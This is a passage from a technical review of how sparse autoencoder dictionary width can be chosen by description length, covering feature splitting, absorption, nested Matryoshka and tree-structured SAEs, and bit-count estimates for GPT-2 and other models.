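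About 21,000 latents were active in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in its text but 10,000 in a figure caption. Neither number is evidence of a bounce, because the researchers used ready-made SAEs and did not vary the width. The count also does not distinguish useful splits from arbitrary ones. If every latent splits into two with equal shares, the entropy rises by one bit and the effective number doubles, whether or not the split is useful. The paper recommends comparing networks under identical SAE settings rather than relying on the absolute counts.

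*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes the activations of DINOv3, a large image model from Meta, using blocks of directions that switch on together, so one feature can have several dimensions. At a fixed error, the description was shortest with two to four directions per block, and shorter than that of an ordinary SAE. This favours features with more than one dimension, but it identifies the best block size rather than the number of features. The best block size also fell as the dictionary grew, so it depended on a dictionary size that the researchers still had to choose.

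## How does description length trade sparsity against dictionary size?

A wider dictionary usually lowers L0 but increases the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. Anthropic's total information captured this trade-off only roughly. In October 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed a more careful way to choose an SAE by its description length. They also gave a formula that lets us calculate how much a wider dictionary must lower L0 to avoid increasing the description length.

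### Choosing an SAE by its description length

In the two-part code for SAEs, the sender transmits the latents' values and the decoder. The description length (DL) counts the bits for both, and its minimum at a tolerance ε is

MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), over all SAEs with Loss(x, x̂) < ε

Ayonrinde and colleagues call an SAE that reaches this minimum ε-MDL-optimal. The minimum is taken only over SAEs, not every possible code, so an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder might need fewer bits. They exclude such autoencoders by requiring independent additivity, which means that a person can understand each latent alone and add up the explanations.

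Finding the optimal SAE takes five steps:

1. Choose the tolerance ε. If the data set is small and the loss is the reconstruction error, measure it on held-out data, which played no part in training.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and sparsities that meet the tolerance.
3. Find out how coarsely the latents' values can be rounded, by lowering the precision until the rounding pushes the loss past the tolerance.
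4. Round the values, count how often each latent takes each rounded value (including zero), and compute the latent's entropy from these frequencies. The sum over all latents is the number of bits per input.
5. Select the SAE with the smallest sum.

The first step leaves the researcher a free choice, which *Structuring Sparsity* bases on how useful the activations are for other tasks. It gradually degraded the activations of the image model DINOv3 and checked when performance on those tasks began to drop. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly dropped until about 20 percent of the variance was gone, but for depth estimation the limit was only about 10 percent.

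In the fourth step, each latent has its own histogram, whereas Anthropic used a single histogram for all the weights. The sum leaves out the decoder, whose length Ayonrinde and colleagues treat as a negligible constant.

The search finds the best of the trained SAEs, which may not be the best possible SAE. It also takes a lot of compute, because each combination of width and sparsity needs its own training run.

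### The cost of an active latent

For quick estimates, Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper bound on the number of bits per input:

DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

B is the number of bits used to encode the strength of one active latent. The term log₂ D is the length in bits of its address, which identifies it in a dictionary of D latents. With 25,000 latents, an address takes about 14.6 bits, and each doubling of the dictionary adds one more. L0 is the average number of active latents, each of which needs both a strength and an address. Inactive latents take no bits, because the receiver sets any latent missing from the message to zero.

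The bound is loose for two reasons. It gives common and rare latents addresses of the same length, although common ones could have shorter codewords. It also counts the bits used to send the active latents in a particular order, which carries no information. When 65 of 25,000 latents are active, their addresses take about 950 bits. Ramírez and Sapiro's code, which records only which latents are active and not their order, would take about 660 bits.

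The address term corrects a bias in the usual comparisons between SAEs. In the 2024 OpenAI study *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues warn that comparing the errors of SAEs with different widths is unfair, because the same number of active latents can convey more information in a wider dictionary, which makes a low error easier to achieve. The formula measures that advantage as one bit per active latent for each doubling of dictionary size.

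### Three codes for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula on GPT-2 by comparing a publicly available SAE for layer 8 with two extreme codes. They assume 7 bits per strength, which is 8-bit precision without the sign bit, because latents are never negative.

| Code | Values sent per token | Entries to choose from | Bits per token, as published | Bits per token, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
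| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible text | 1 | 50,257^128 | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The SAE needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) bits, with 7 bits for each active latent's value and 14.6 for its address. The raw activations need 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits and no addresses, because the sender transmits all 768 neurons in a fixed order. Unlike latents, neurons can be negative, so a sign bit for each would raise the total to 6,144. The last code has a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, which are the pieces of text that the model reads. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and only one entry is active at a time, so its address takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits.

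The published figure for this last code, 13,993 bits, is wrong. It multiplies the bits for the strength by the bits for the address, but the paper's own formula adds them, which gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. Answering a reader's question, Ayonrinde and colleagues confirmed that they had multiplied and pointed out that 1,999 bits would still exceed the SAE's 1,405. The SAE's code is still the shortest of the three, but the sparse extreme now takes less than half as many bits as the raw activations, whereas the published figures make it by far the longest. The example is meant to show that a criterion based on bits penalises extreme sparsity, and with the corrected figure the penalty is much smaller than the paper suggests.

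The SAE's advantage over raw activations is also smaller than it looks. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the SAE is lossy and explains only 93 percent of the variance, while the other two codes are lossless apart from rounding. A dense code could also save bits if it were allowed the same error. For values with a Gaussian distribution, an ideal code with a squared error of 7 percent of the variance needs ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits per value, and no other distribution with that variance needs more. All 768 neurons would then take at most about 1,470 bits, close to the SAE's 1,405. Since 1,405 is itself an upper bound, the SAE's code may well be shorter, but these figures don't show how much shorter.

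### When a wider dictionary pays

Suppose we double the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 latents and keep the error the same. Each active latent now takes 22.6 bits instead of 21.6, so the description gets shorter only if the number of active latents (L0) drops from 65 to below 65 × 21.6 / 22.6 ≈ 62.1, a reduction of more than 4.4 percent.

The general rule uses an elasticity. Let E be the percentage by which L0 falls when D grows by 1 percent at the same error. The description length is a product, so its percentage change is the sum of the percentage changes in its two factors. The first factor, L0, falls by E percent. The second, B + log₂ D, grows by 0.01/ln 2 bits, which is a share of 1/(ln 2 × (B + log₂ D)) percent. Widening the dictionary therefore pays as long as

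E > 1 / (ln 2 × (B + log₂ D))

With B = 7, this threshold is 0.085 for a dictionary of 1,000 latents, 0.067 for 25,000 and 0.054 for a million. It falls as the dictionary grows because one more bit is a smaller fraction of the bits each active latent already takes.

The description can be shortest at an intermediate width only if E is above the threshold for narrow dictionaries and below it for wide ones. The threshold also falls as the dictionary widens, so E has to fall faster than the threshold, and it isn't enough for each doubling to help less than the last.

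A pure power law fails this test. If L0 is proportional to D^(−a), then E equals a at every width. Once a exceeds the threshold, it does so for all larger dictionaries, so widening keeps shortening the description until the power law breaks down, at the latest when L0 reaches 1. If a starts below the threshold, the description first gets longer and then shorter, so the turning point is a maximum. With a = 0.06, for instance, the description is longest at about 135,000 latents. The shortest description is therefore always at one end of the range.

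We can use measurements on large models to check how E behaves in practice. Gao and colleagues trained top-k SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, and fitted a formula that predicts the error from the width and the number of active latents (L0). The first row of the table is an SAE with 131,072 latents, 64 of them active, for which the formula predicts an error of 37 percent of the variance. The other rows show the L0 at which the formula predicts the same error for wider SAEs.

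| Width D | L0 at the same error | Elasticity E | Threshold for B = 7 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 1,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 24.5 | 0.36 | 0.053 | about 660 |
| 16,777,216 | 11.4 | 0.21 | 0.047 | about 350 |

E falls as the dictionary grows, but at 16.8 million latents it is still more than four times the threshold. The first doubling alone lowers L0 from 64 to about 44, and a drop to 61.4 would have been enough to keep the description length from rising. If the decoder's bits aren't counted, Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula therefore selects the widest dictionary anyone has trained on this layer, as sparsity alone would.

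A minimum could still exist at larger widths. The fitted formula includes an error floor that no increase in width removes. At a stricter tolerance of 20 percent of the variance, this floor keeps L0 above about 30, so E must eventually drop to zero. Extrapolating the formula puts the minimum near 10^16 latents. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is unreliable, but it suggests that the minimum lies well outside the range researchers can search.

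Gao and colleagues fitted a single layer, and other layers may behave differently. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analysed 844 SAEs covering every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Extra width reduced error more slowly in the middle and final layers than near the start or at about five sixths of the depth. If this pattern holds, the same tolerance could lead to different best widths in different layers. However, SAEs of different widths received different amounts of training, which may account for some of the variation.

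Zaher and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the shape of the activations. They separately trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature they could set independently. Dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. SAEs reproduced flat surfaces almost perfectly. If this kind of remaining error causes L0 to level off in a language model, description length could reach a minimum at some dictionary size because the activations are curved rather than because the network has that many features. This is another reason to be cautious about treating the dictionary size at the minimum as the number of features in the network.

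### Paying for the dictionary

The totals so far leave out the bits for the decoder. For a given SAE, including them makes little difference to the total. The 25,000 directions of the GPT-2 SAE have 768 entries each, so at 7 bits per entry they take about 134 million bits. If the sender transmits a billion activations, that adds 0.13 bits per token.

The argument fails when the dictionary can grow with the data. A lookup table could store the activation for each of a billion training tokens as its own entry. Only one entry is active at a time, and its address takes log₂ 10^9 ≈ 30 bits. The table reproduces the training data exactly and, if the dictionary isn't counted, uses less than 1/40 as many bits as the SAE. But each entry takes 5,376 bits to store and is used for only one token, so the total with the dictionary is about 5,406 bits per token, slightly more than for the raw activations.

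Recent papers differ on whether to count the bits needed to describe the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* divides them by the number of tokens and adds them to the bits for which blocks are active, their values and the leftover error. Mencattini and colleagues assume that sender and receiver agreed on the SAE in advance, so the dictionary adds no bits, however large it is. Their convention is suitable for measuring how efficiently a particular SAE communicates, but not for choosing a width, because it leaves only the number of active latents to compare, which favours ever wider dictionaries.

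When the sender spreads the cost of the dictionary over N tokens, the description length for GPT-2 becomes

L0 × (B + log₂ D) + 5,376 × D / N

The last term grows in proportion to D, so it eventually outweighs any saving from sparsity. Description length therefore has a minimum at a finite D even if L0 falls as a power law in D. For example, if widening the GPT-2 SAE lowered L0 with a constant elasticity of 0.3, the best width would be about 2.2 million latents for 100 million tokens and about 14 million for a billion tokens.

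In this example, the two answers differ only because the sample size changes, while the network, the SAEs and the tolerance stay the same. The same happened with the image dictionaries of Ramírez and Sapiro, where more patches could justify more atoms. This is correct under MDL, since a larger sample supports finer distinctions. But it is a problem for anyone who wants the best width to be the number of features in the network, because the network has the same features however many tokens a researcher collects.

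Measuring the error on held-out data also rules out the lookup table, even without counting the bits needed to store it. A new text produces activations that aren't in the table, so the receiver gets the closest stored one instead. By the earlier calculation for Gaussian values, if activations were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, the table would need roughly 2^1,470 entries to cover new ones to within 7 percent of the variance. Real activations are much less spread out, but even a billion entries is only about 2^30. However, Ayonrinde and colleagues note that they can't always exclude solutions that resemble lookup tables, because one can pass if the error tolerance is loose enough.

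A held-out test penalises memorising but not width itself. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 for each latent, so it can't have stored the tokens one by one. An SAE like this can pass a held-out test, and if the description length leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary, it will be shorter for this SAE than for any narrower one with the same error. Only counting those bits limits the width of dictionaries that generalise well.

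### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues ran the full procedure on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The SAEs took the images as input, so the study tests the criterion on pixels rather than network activations. They used BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of the top-k design that keeps the largest values across a batch of images, so that complicated images can use more latents than simple ones.

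The researchers matched the SAEs at a mean squared error of 0.0150 on held-out images. They trained most SAEs for more than 1,000 passes through the data, until the held-out error stopped improving, and stopped early if an SAE began to overfit. Rounding each nonzero value to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001, which is roughly how closely they could match the SAEs' errors.

Narrow dictionaries with many active latents gave long descriptions. The length grew linearly with L0, which indicates that most of the bits went into the values. The latents were small fragments that could belong to many different digits, and in the densest SAEs they spread over the image with no recognisable shape. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents also gave long descriptions, because the addresses took many bits. Their latents looked like whole digits from the data set, with some noise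 from early stopping.

The shortest description lay in between, similar to the bounce in Anthropic's artificial data. Its latents were long line segments, or pen strokes, that several digits could share, whereas minimising L0 alone would have favoured whole digits. This is the study's best evidence for the criterion, because strokes are natural parts of handwritten digits and nothing in the procedure specifies them.

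This result depends on measuring error on held-out images. A lookup table of MNIST's 60,000 training images would need only 16 bits for an address and 5 for a strength, far less than a code that combines many strokes. The table fails because it doesn't reproduce new images well enough.

The data set is also small enough that omitting the bits needed to encode the dictionary matters. A direction with one entry for each of the 784 pixels takes 3,920 bits at the same 5-bit precision, so every thousand latents add about 65 bits per image when spread over 60,000 images. Including these bits would move the minimum towards a narrower dictionary, by an amount that depends on how flat the curve is near its lowest point. The latents in that dictionary might still represent strokes, or they might represent shorter pieces.

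Ayonrinde and colleagues also noticed that the description began to lengthen at about the width where more latents stopped activating altogether. They didn't test this systematically. If the pattern held elsewhere, researchers could save compute by counting silent latents instead of running the full procedure. It would also support Conjecture's use of permanently silent latents as a sign that a dictionary is too large. But the number of silent latents depends heavily on how the SAE is trained. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents were silent without countermeasures, but only 7 percent were silent in their 16-million-latent SAE after they changed the initialisation and added a loss term that puts silent latents back to use.

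## When does the shortest description split, merge or nest features?

Total bit counts like those for GPT-2 don't show which features a shorter description would contain. With two yes/no features, we can list the candidate dictionaries and count their bits exactly. Ayonrinde and colleagues work through two such cases, where the sparsest dictionary doesn't necessarily have the shortest description.

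### A latent for a combination

Two of the codes compared earlier for correlated causes represent features A and B differently. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, while the split dictionary has latents for "A and B", "only A" and "only B". Both reconstruct every activation exactly, but splitting always lowers L0 because an input with both features activates one latent instead of two.

The number of bits doesn't always fall. In the table, A and B are again each present on 10 percent of inputs, so L0 is 0.2 without splitting.

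| Correlation | Inputs with both | L0 if split | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 0.16 | 2.4% | 0.176 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.924 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.145 | 0.938 | 0.837 | 0.826 |

When A and B are independent, splitting adds 0.016 bits, because the sender encodes the three latents separately even though activity in one rules out the other two. At a correlation of 0.5, splitting saves about 11 percent. Splitting breaks even at a correlation of about 0.16, where B is present on about a quarter of the inputs that contain A, compared with a tenth of all inputs.

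Ayonrinde and colleagues hope that description length will limit undesirable splitting, which they define as splitting that only recombines directions already in the dictionary. They contrast this with splits that add a natural concept, such as when a latent for mathematical terminology is replaced by latents for quantifiers and for category theory.

Splitting shortens the description when two rare features, A and B, occur together more than about 2.7 times as often as they would by chance. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two features, and q the probability that both are present. When all three probabilities are small, a third latent for the combination takes about q × (log₂(1/q) + 1.44) bits and saves about q × (log₂(1/p_A) + log₂(1/p_B)) bits on the other two latents. These amounts are equal when q is about e × p_A × p_B, where e ≈ 2.72 and p_A × p_B is the probability that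 both features would be present by chance.

Two medical concepts that each occur on 1 percent of tokens pass this threshold if one occurs on 3 percent of the tokens that contain the other, a correlation of only 0.02. In the GPT-2 SAE, the average latent is active on 0.26 percent of tokens, which would put the threshold at a correlation below 0.005. So the bit count rules out latents for combinations of unrelated features, but favours a combined latent for almost any pair of concepts that often occur together.

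The bits for the extra direction hardly change this. If the two medical concepts coincide on a tenth of their occurrences, splitting saves 0.002 bits per token, which offsets the 5,376 bits for the direction after about 2.7 million tokens. Varying strengths matter more, because one latent can't convey two strengths that vary independently, so the split dictionary may fail to meet the error tolerance. If the two strengths always vary together, splitting also saves the bits for one strength each time both features are present.

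A fixed width also discourages splitting, because a latent for a combination takes the place of one for a new concept. Mencattini and colleagues derive the condition for splitting in an SAE with two latents and three concepts, a, b and c. One latent for "a and b" and one for b give a lower error than one for b and one for c if a and b occur together without c more often than c occurs with at most one of a and b. Splitting can therefore happen in narrow dictionaries as well as wide ones.

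### One latent for several features

Merging replaces several latents with one and discards the differences between them. This loses nothing if A and B always occur together, but if they occasionally occur apart, the choice depends on how much error is allowed. At a correlation of 0.9, a single latent that is active when both are present makes an error on 1.8 percent of inputs, and its average squared error is 9 percent of the activations' mean square. This latent takes 0.44 bits, while the three-latent dictionary takes 0.59. A researcher who tolerates a squared error of 10 percent would therefore select the merged feature, and one who tolerates only 2 percent would select the three narrower ones.

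When the number of latents is limited, even independent features can be worth merging. Suppose a and b are independent, each is present on 60 percent of inputs, and the SAE has only one latent for them. A latent for a alone has an average squared error of 0.60, because it always misses b. A latent for both is wrong only when exactly one is present, so its error is 0.48. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that merging depends on how often concepts occur together, and that correlation is at best a proxy for how often they do.

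Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one general direction should replace a whole family of specific ones, such as "fruit" for "apple", "banana" and "pear". In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a part of its own with squared length α². Suppose k children are present at once and each active latent adds λ to the loss. Separate latents cost λk and leave no error. A single parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent is cheaper when

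λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold for merging is λ = 2α² for two children and λ = 1.5α² for three, so merging becomes easier as more siblings occur together. The penalty λ applies to each active latent and is measured in units of squared error. In a description length, this penalty comes from encoding which latent is active and how strongly.

In 30 artificial settings, the point at which the parent feature gave the shorter description was within 6 percent of the prediction. Trained top-k SAEs approximately matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a language model, Pythia-160M, is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that the geometry of the SAE's directions varied across word families in the predicted order, including held-out families. However, they had replaced their preregistered measure after finding that it depended mostly on family size.

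### Animals and birds

Ayonrinde and colleagues' second case has a parent feature, "animal", and a child, "bird", which is present only if the parent is. Suppose half of all inputs contain an animal and a quarter contain a bird. One possible dictionary has latents for "animal" and "bird". Another replaces "animal" with "generic animal", which is active only for animals that aren't birds. In the second dictionary, the direction for "bird" must include the direction for "animal".

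| Latents | Code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal; bird | Each encoded separately | 0.75 | 1.81 |
| Generic animal; bird | Each encoded separately | 0.50 | 1.62 |
| Animal; bird | "Bird" sent only if "animal" is active | 0.75 | 1.50 |

With the nested code in the last row, the sender uses one bit to indicate whether there is an animal. Half the time there is one, and the sender then needs a second bit to indicate whether it is a bird. The average is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits. The three possible inputs (no animal, another animal, a bird) have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so their joint entropy is also 1.5 bits. This match holds in general because the entropy of a pair equals the entropy of the first member plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known. The nested code therefore never takes more bits than either flat code, in which the sender encodes every latent separately.

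The expected L0 of the nested dictionary is the probability of "animal" plus the probability of "bird", which is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The paper instead adds the probability of "animal" to the probability of "bird" given "animal", which would give 1.0. Minimising L0 would favour "generic animal" with either figure.

In a flat dictionary, feature absorption, in which a general latent does not fire where a more specific latent has taken over its direction, also gives the shorter description, at 1.62 bits against 1.81. This holds whenever the parent (the general feature) is present on at most half of inputs. For a rare child (the specific feature), absorption saves about log₂((1 − p)/p) bits each time the child occurs, where p is the parent's probability. If the parent is present on 10 percent of inputs, the saving is about 3.2 bits. Replacing L0 with description length therefore does not prevent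 absorption as long as the code treats latents separately.

A nested code removes the incentive but doesn't always create the opposite one. The sender could also start with "bird" and send "generic animal" only if there is no bird. That code also takes 1.5 bits, so the two dictionaries tie. The bit count favours the intact "animal" latent only if the code allows a child to depend on its parent but allows no other dependencies.

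If each strength takes 7 bits to send, the nested dictionary sends two for every bird and the absorbed dictionary sends one, for totals of 6.75 and 5.12 bits. The nested code can make up this difference only if it also predicts the child's strength from the parent's. It can't do that when the two strengths vary independently, but then the absorbed dictionary can't reproduce them with a single latent.

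A nested code requires the encoder and decoder to share the same hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose SAEs whose latents form trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is. They argue that such trees preserve independent additivity, because each child has a single path to the top and a person can understand each tree separately. The encoder sends the hierarchy only once, and naming each child's parent takes at most log₂ D bits.

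The blocks of directions in *Structuring Sparsity* are a special case in which all the children are active whenever the parent is, so one label identifies the whole block. With 4,096 blocks of four directions and eight blocks active, identifying the active blocks takes about 81 bits. Identifying the same 32 directions one by one among 16,384 takes about 330 bits.

### Absorption in language models

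In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption and showed that training for sparsity produces it. A small SAE trained on four artificial features recovered all of them when the features were independent. They then made one feature (the child), present on 5 percent of inputs, occur only together with another (the parent), present on 25 percent. The parent's latent stopped responding when the child was present, and the child's latent came to represent the sum of both directions. Description length in a flat code would also have favoured absorption, at 1.01 bits for the two latents against 1.10 without it. A nested code would have needed 0.99 bits.

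They also proved that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty in this setting without adding any error. When they varied the parent's strength, absorption became partial. The parent's latent stayed active alongside the child, but at about 0.2 instead of 1, to correct the reconstruction.

For language models, Chanin and colleagues used spelling, where the right answer is known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word and recorded its activations on that word. In one SAE, a latent that seemed to respond to words starting with S did not activate on "short", but a second latent, which responds to variants of "short", did. The second latent's direction overlapped only slightly with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent was about five times as active as the first one usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the second latent strongly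 reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

To measure how often this happens, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read the first letter from the activations. They counted an absorption when three conditions held:

1. The probe identified the letter correctly, but none of the SAE's main latents for that letter was active.
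2. Switching off one other latent harmed the model's answer clearly more than switching off any other.
3. That latent's direction overlapped with the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for two other models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also covers only spelling, and only the first 18 layers of Gemma-2-2B, because in later layers the model has moved the letter information away from the word.

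*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to training objectives that score sparsity on each input separately, and reports that penalising inconsistency across inputs reduces both. The animal example suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because entropies depend on how often a latent is active across the whole sample, yet they still favour absorption in a flat code.

### Matryoshka SAEs

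*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known nested design. The method puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before. For Gemma-2-2B, the five dictionaries used the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss sums the reconstruction errors of all five, so each dictionary must reconstruct the activation without using later latents.

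This penalizes absorption. Suppose "animal" is in the smallest dictionary and "bird" only in a larger one, and their directions are orthogonal unit vectors. The smallest dictionary's squared error on each bird is 1 if "animal" is active and 2 if it is silent, and a bird latent in the larger dictionary can't reduce that error.

Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same data. The first two rows below use Chanin and colleagues' spelling task.

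| At L0 = 40 | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Nesting thus removed most of the absorption and splitting on this task, but reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50 percent longer. When the researchers put the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions worsened about equally with both designs at higher L0. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a general latent without such gaps and a separate one for "Lily".

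In a Matryoshka SAE, the balance between general latents and accurate reconstruction depends on choices made before training. Giving more weight to the larger dictionaries brought the reconstruction's effect on the model's predictions close to that of an ordinary SAE, but increased absorption. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five did much the same. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs over other designs did not extend to models that play chess or Othello, where researchers can check latents against the state of the board.

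Bussmann and colleagues did not report description lengths. By the formula in the previous section, both SAEs in the table take up to 40 × (7 + 16) = 920 bits per token, and the ordinary one has the lower error. A flat description length would therefore favour the ordinary SAE, which has ten times as much absorption. A code that used the hierarchy might reverse this, but a Matryoshka SAE only orders its latents and doesn't specify each latent's parent.

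Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, also measured reconstruction error instead of bits. They compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary SAEs whose least important latents they had pruned. The Matryoshka SAEs had lower error at every dictionary size, but the pruned SAEs' latents were more interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues had found about equal interpretability when they compared full dictionaries.

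Nesting may also replace absorption with merging. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features break narrow SAEs, and the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is narrow. In the animal example, suppose the smallest dictionary has one latent and no offset. The pure "animal" direction gives an average squared error of 0.25, while a mixture of 0.85 "animal" and 0.53 "bird" lowers it to about 0.10. The later dictionaries discourage this mixture because they have to correct it on animals that aren't birds. In Bussmann and colleagues' artificial data, the learned directions overlapped only slightly with the wrong features.

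### Tree-structured SAEs

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) built an SAE close to the one Ayonrinde and colleagues had proposed. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can be active only when the parent is. Training periodically moves permanently silent children to parents that are often active or leave large errors. On GPT-2, with about 24,000 latents, the tree matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and reconstructed activations better. But it had many more permanently silent latents than other designs.

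With the assigned parents, one could use the nested code, but Cao and colleagues did not count bits either. Their results also show why a short nested description need not reflect a real hierarchy. Researchers usually identify a parent by checking that it is active whenever the child is, but they found that unrelated pairs can pass this test. One latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of a latent for political words like "Republican" because it was also weakly active on those words. Another latent was active on 20 percent of tokens, had no recognisable meaning, and passed as the parent of many others.

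The nested code also saves bits on such pairs, because the saving depends only on when latents are active. If a rare child latent is active only when its parent is, and the parent is active on 20 percent of tokens, sending the child conditionally saves about log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 2.3 bits per occurrence, whether or not the two are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, that the parent's direction point towards the child's concept. They estimate the concept's direction with a probe trained to detect when the child is active. Their tree satisfied both requirements more often than the other SAEs they tested, though some of its pairs still failed the second.

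## Do dictionaries trained on real models settle on one granularity?

The features in the last examples had a known hierarchy, such as birds among animals. A trained model's features aren't known in advance, so researchers compare dictionaries of different widths and check whether they agree. If a layer had a fixed stock of features, L0 at a given error would stop falling once the dictionary had a latent for each of them, and the description would be shortest at about that width. If wider dictionaries keep capturing useful distinctions, L0 keeps falling, and the description may keep getting shorter up to the largest width researchers can train.

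### New latents and recombined ones

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with the same sparsity penalty, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304.

Their first method, SAE stitching, adds latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one. They call a latent novel if adding it lowers the narrower SAE's error, because it carries information that SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the stitched SAE now represents the same thing twice. Testing every combination would take too much compute, so they sorted latents into these two groups by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A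 GPT-2 latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the narrower SAE is below 0.7.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE were novel compared with the narrowest, and adding them reduced the error by almost 10 percent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", a feature the narrowest SAE did not capture at all. When this latent was active, the narrowest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the second-narrowest SAE's error was only 0.29 higher.

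Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the narrower SAE, so Leask and colleagues linked each one to its counterparts there and swapped whole linked groups. These swaps almost always lowered L0. By alternating between adding novel latents and making swaps, they turned the SAE with 768 latents step by step into the one with 12,288. Both changes help a wider dictionary reach a lower L0 at the same error. Swaps lower L0 directly, while novel latents reduce the error, which leaves room for a stronger sparsity penalty.

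Some reconstruction latents had several counterparts, as if the wider SAE had merged a latent for "blue" and a latent for "square" into one for "blue square". With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can have six latents, two of which are active on each input, or nine latents for the combinations, one of which is active. If all nine combinations are equally common, encoding each latent separately takes 5.5 bits per input with the six latents and 4.5 with the nine. Minimising this count therefore selects the combinations, even though colour and shape are independent. A code that uses the fact that each input has exactly one colour and one shape takes the same log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits with either dictionary.

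To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE. It rewrote each of 49,152 GPT-2 directions as a sum of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

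This is good evidence that many latents in wide SAEs are partly combinations. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Some of the parts are also odd. For example, the latent for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the width that suits the task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

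### A bit count for eight GPT-2 SAEs

Leask and colleagues report L0 and squared error for all eight SAEs, which allows a rough bit count. The bits for the latents alone aren't comparable because the errors differ, so suppose the sender also transmits a correction that brings every reconstruction to the accuracy of the widest SAE, whose squared error is 1.14. If the reconstruction residual is Gaussian with the same variance in all 768 dimensions, the correction takes 384 × log₂(error/1.14) bits. If the residual varies in only half of the dimensions, the correction takes half as many bits.

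| Width | L0 | Squared error | Bits for latents | Total, leftover in 768 dimensions | Total, leftover in 384 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 1,066 | 825 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 | 1,064 | 879 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 | 1,068 | 928 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 | 1,056 | 957 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 | 1,041 | 972 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 | 1,011 | 969 |
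| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 991 | 974 |
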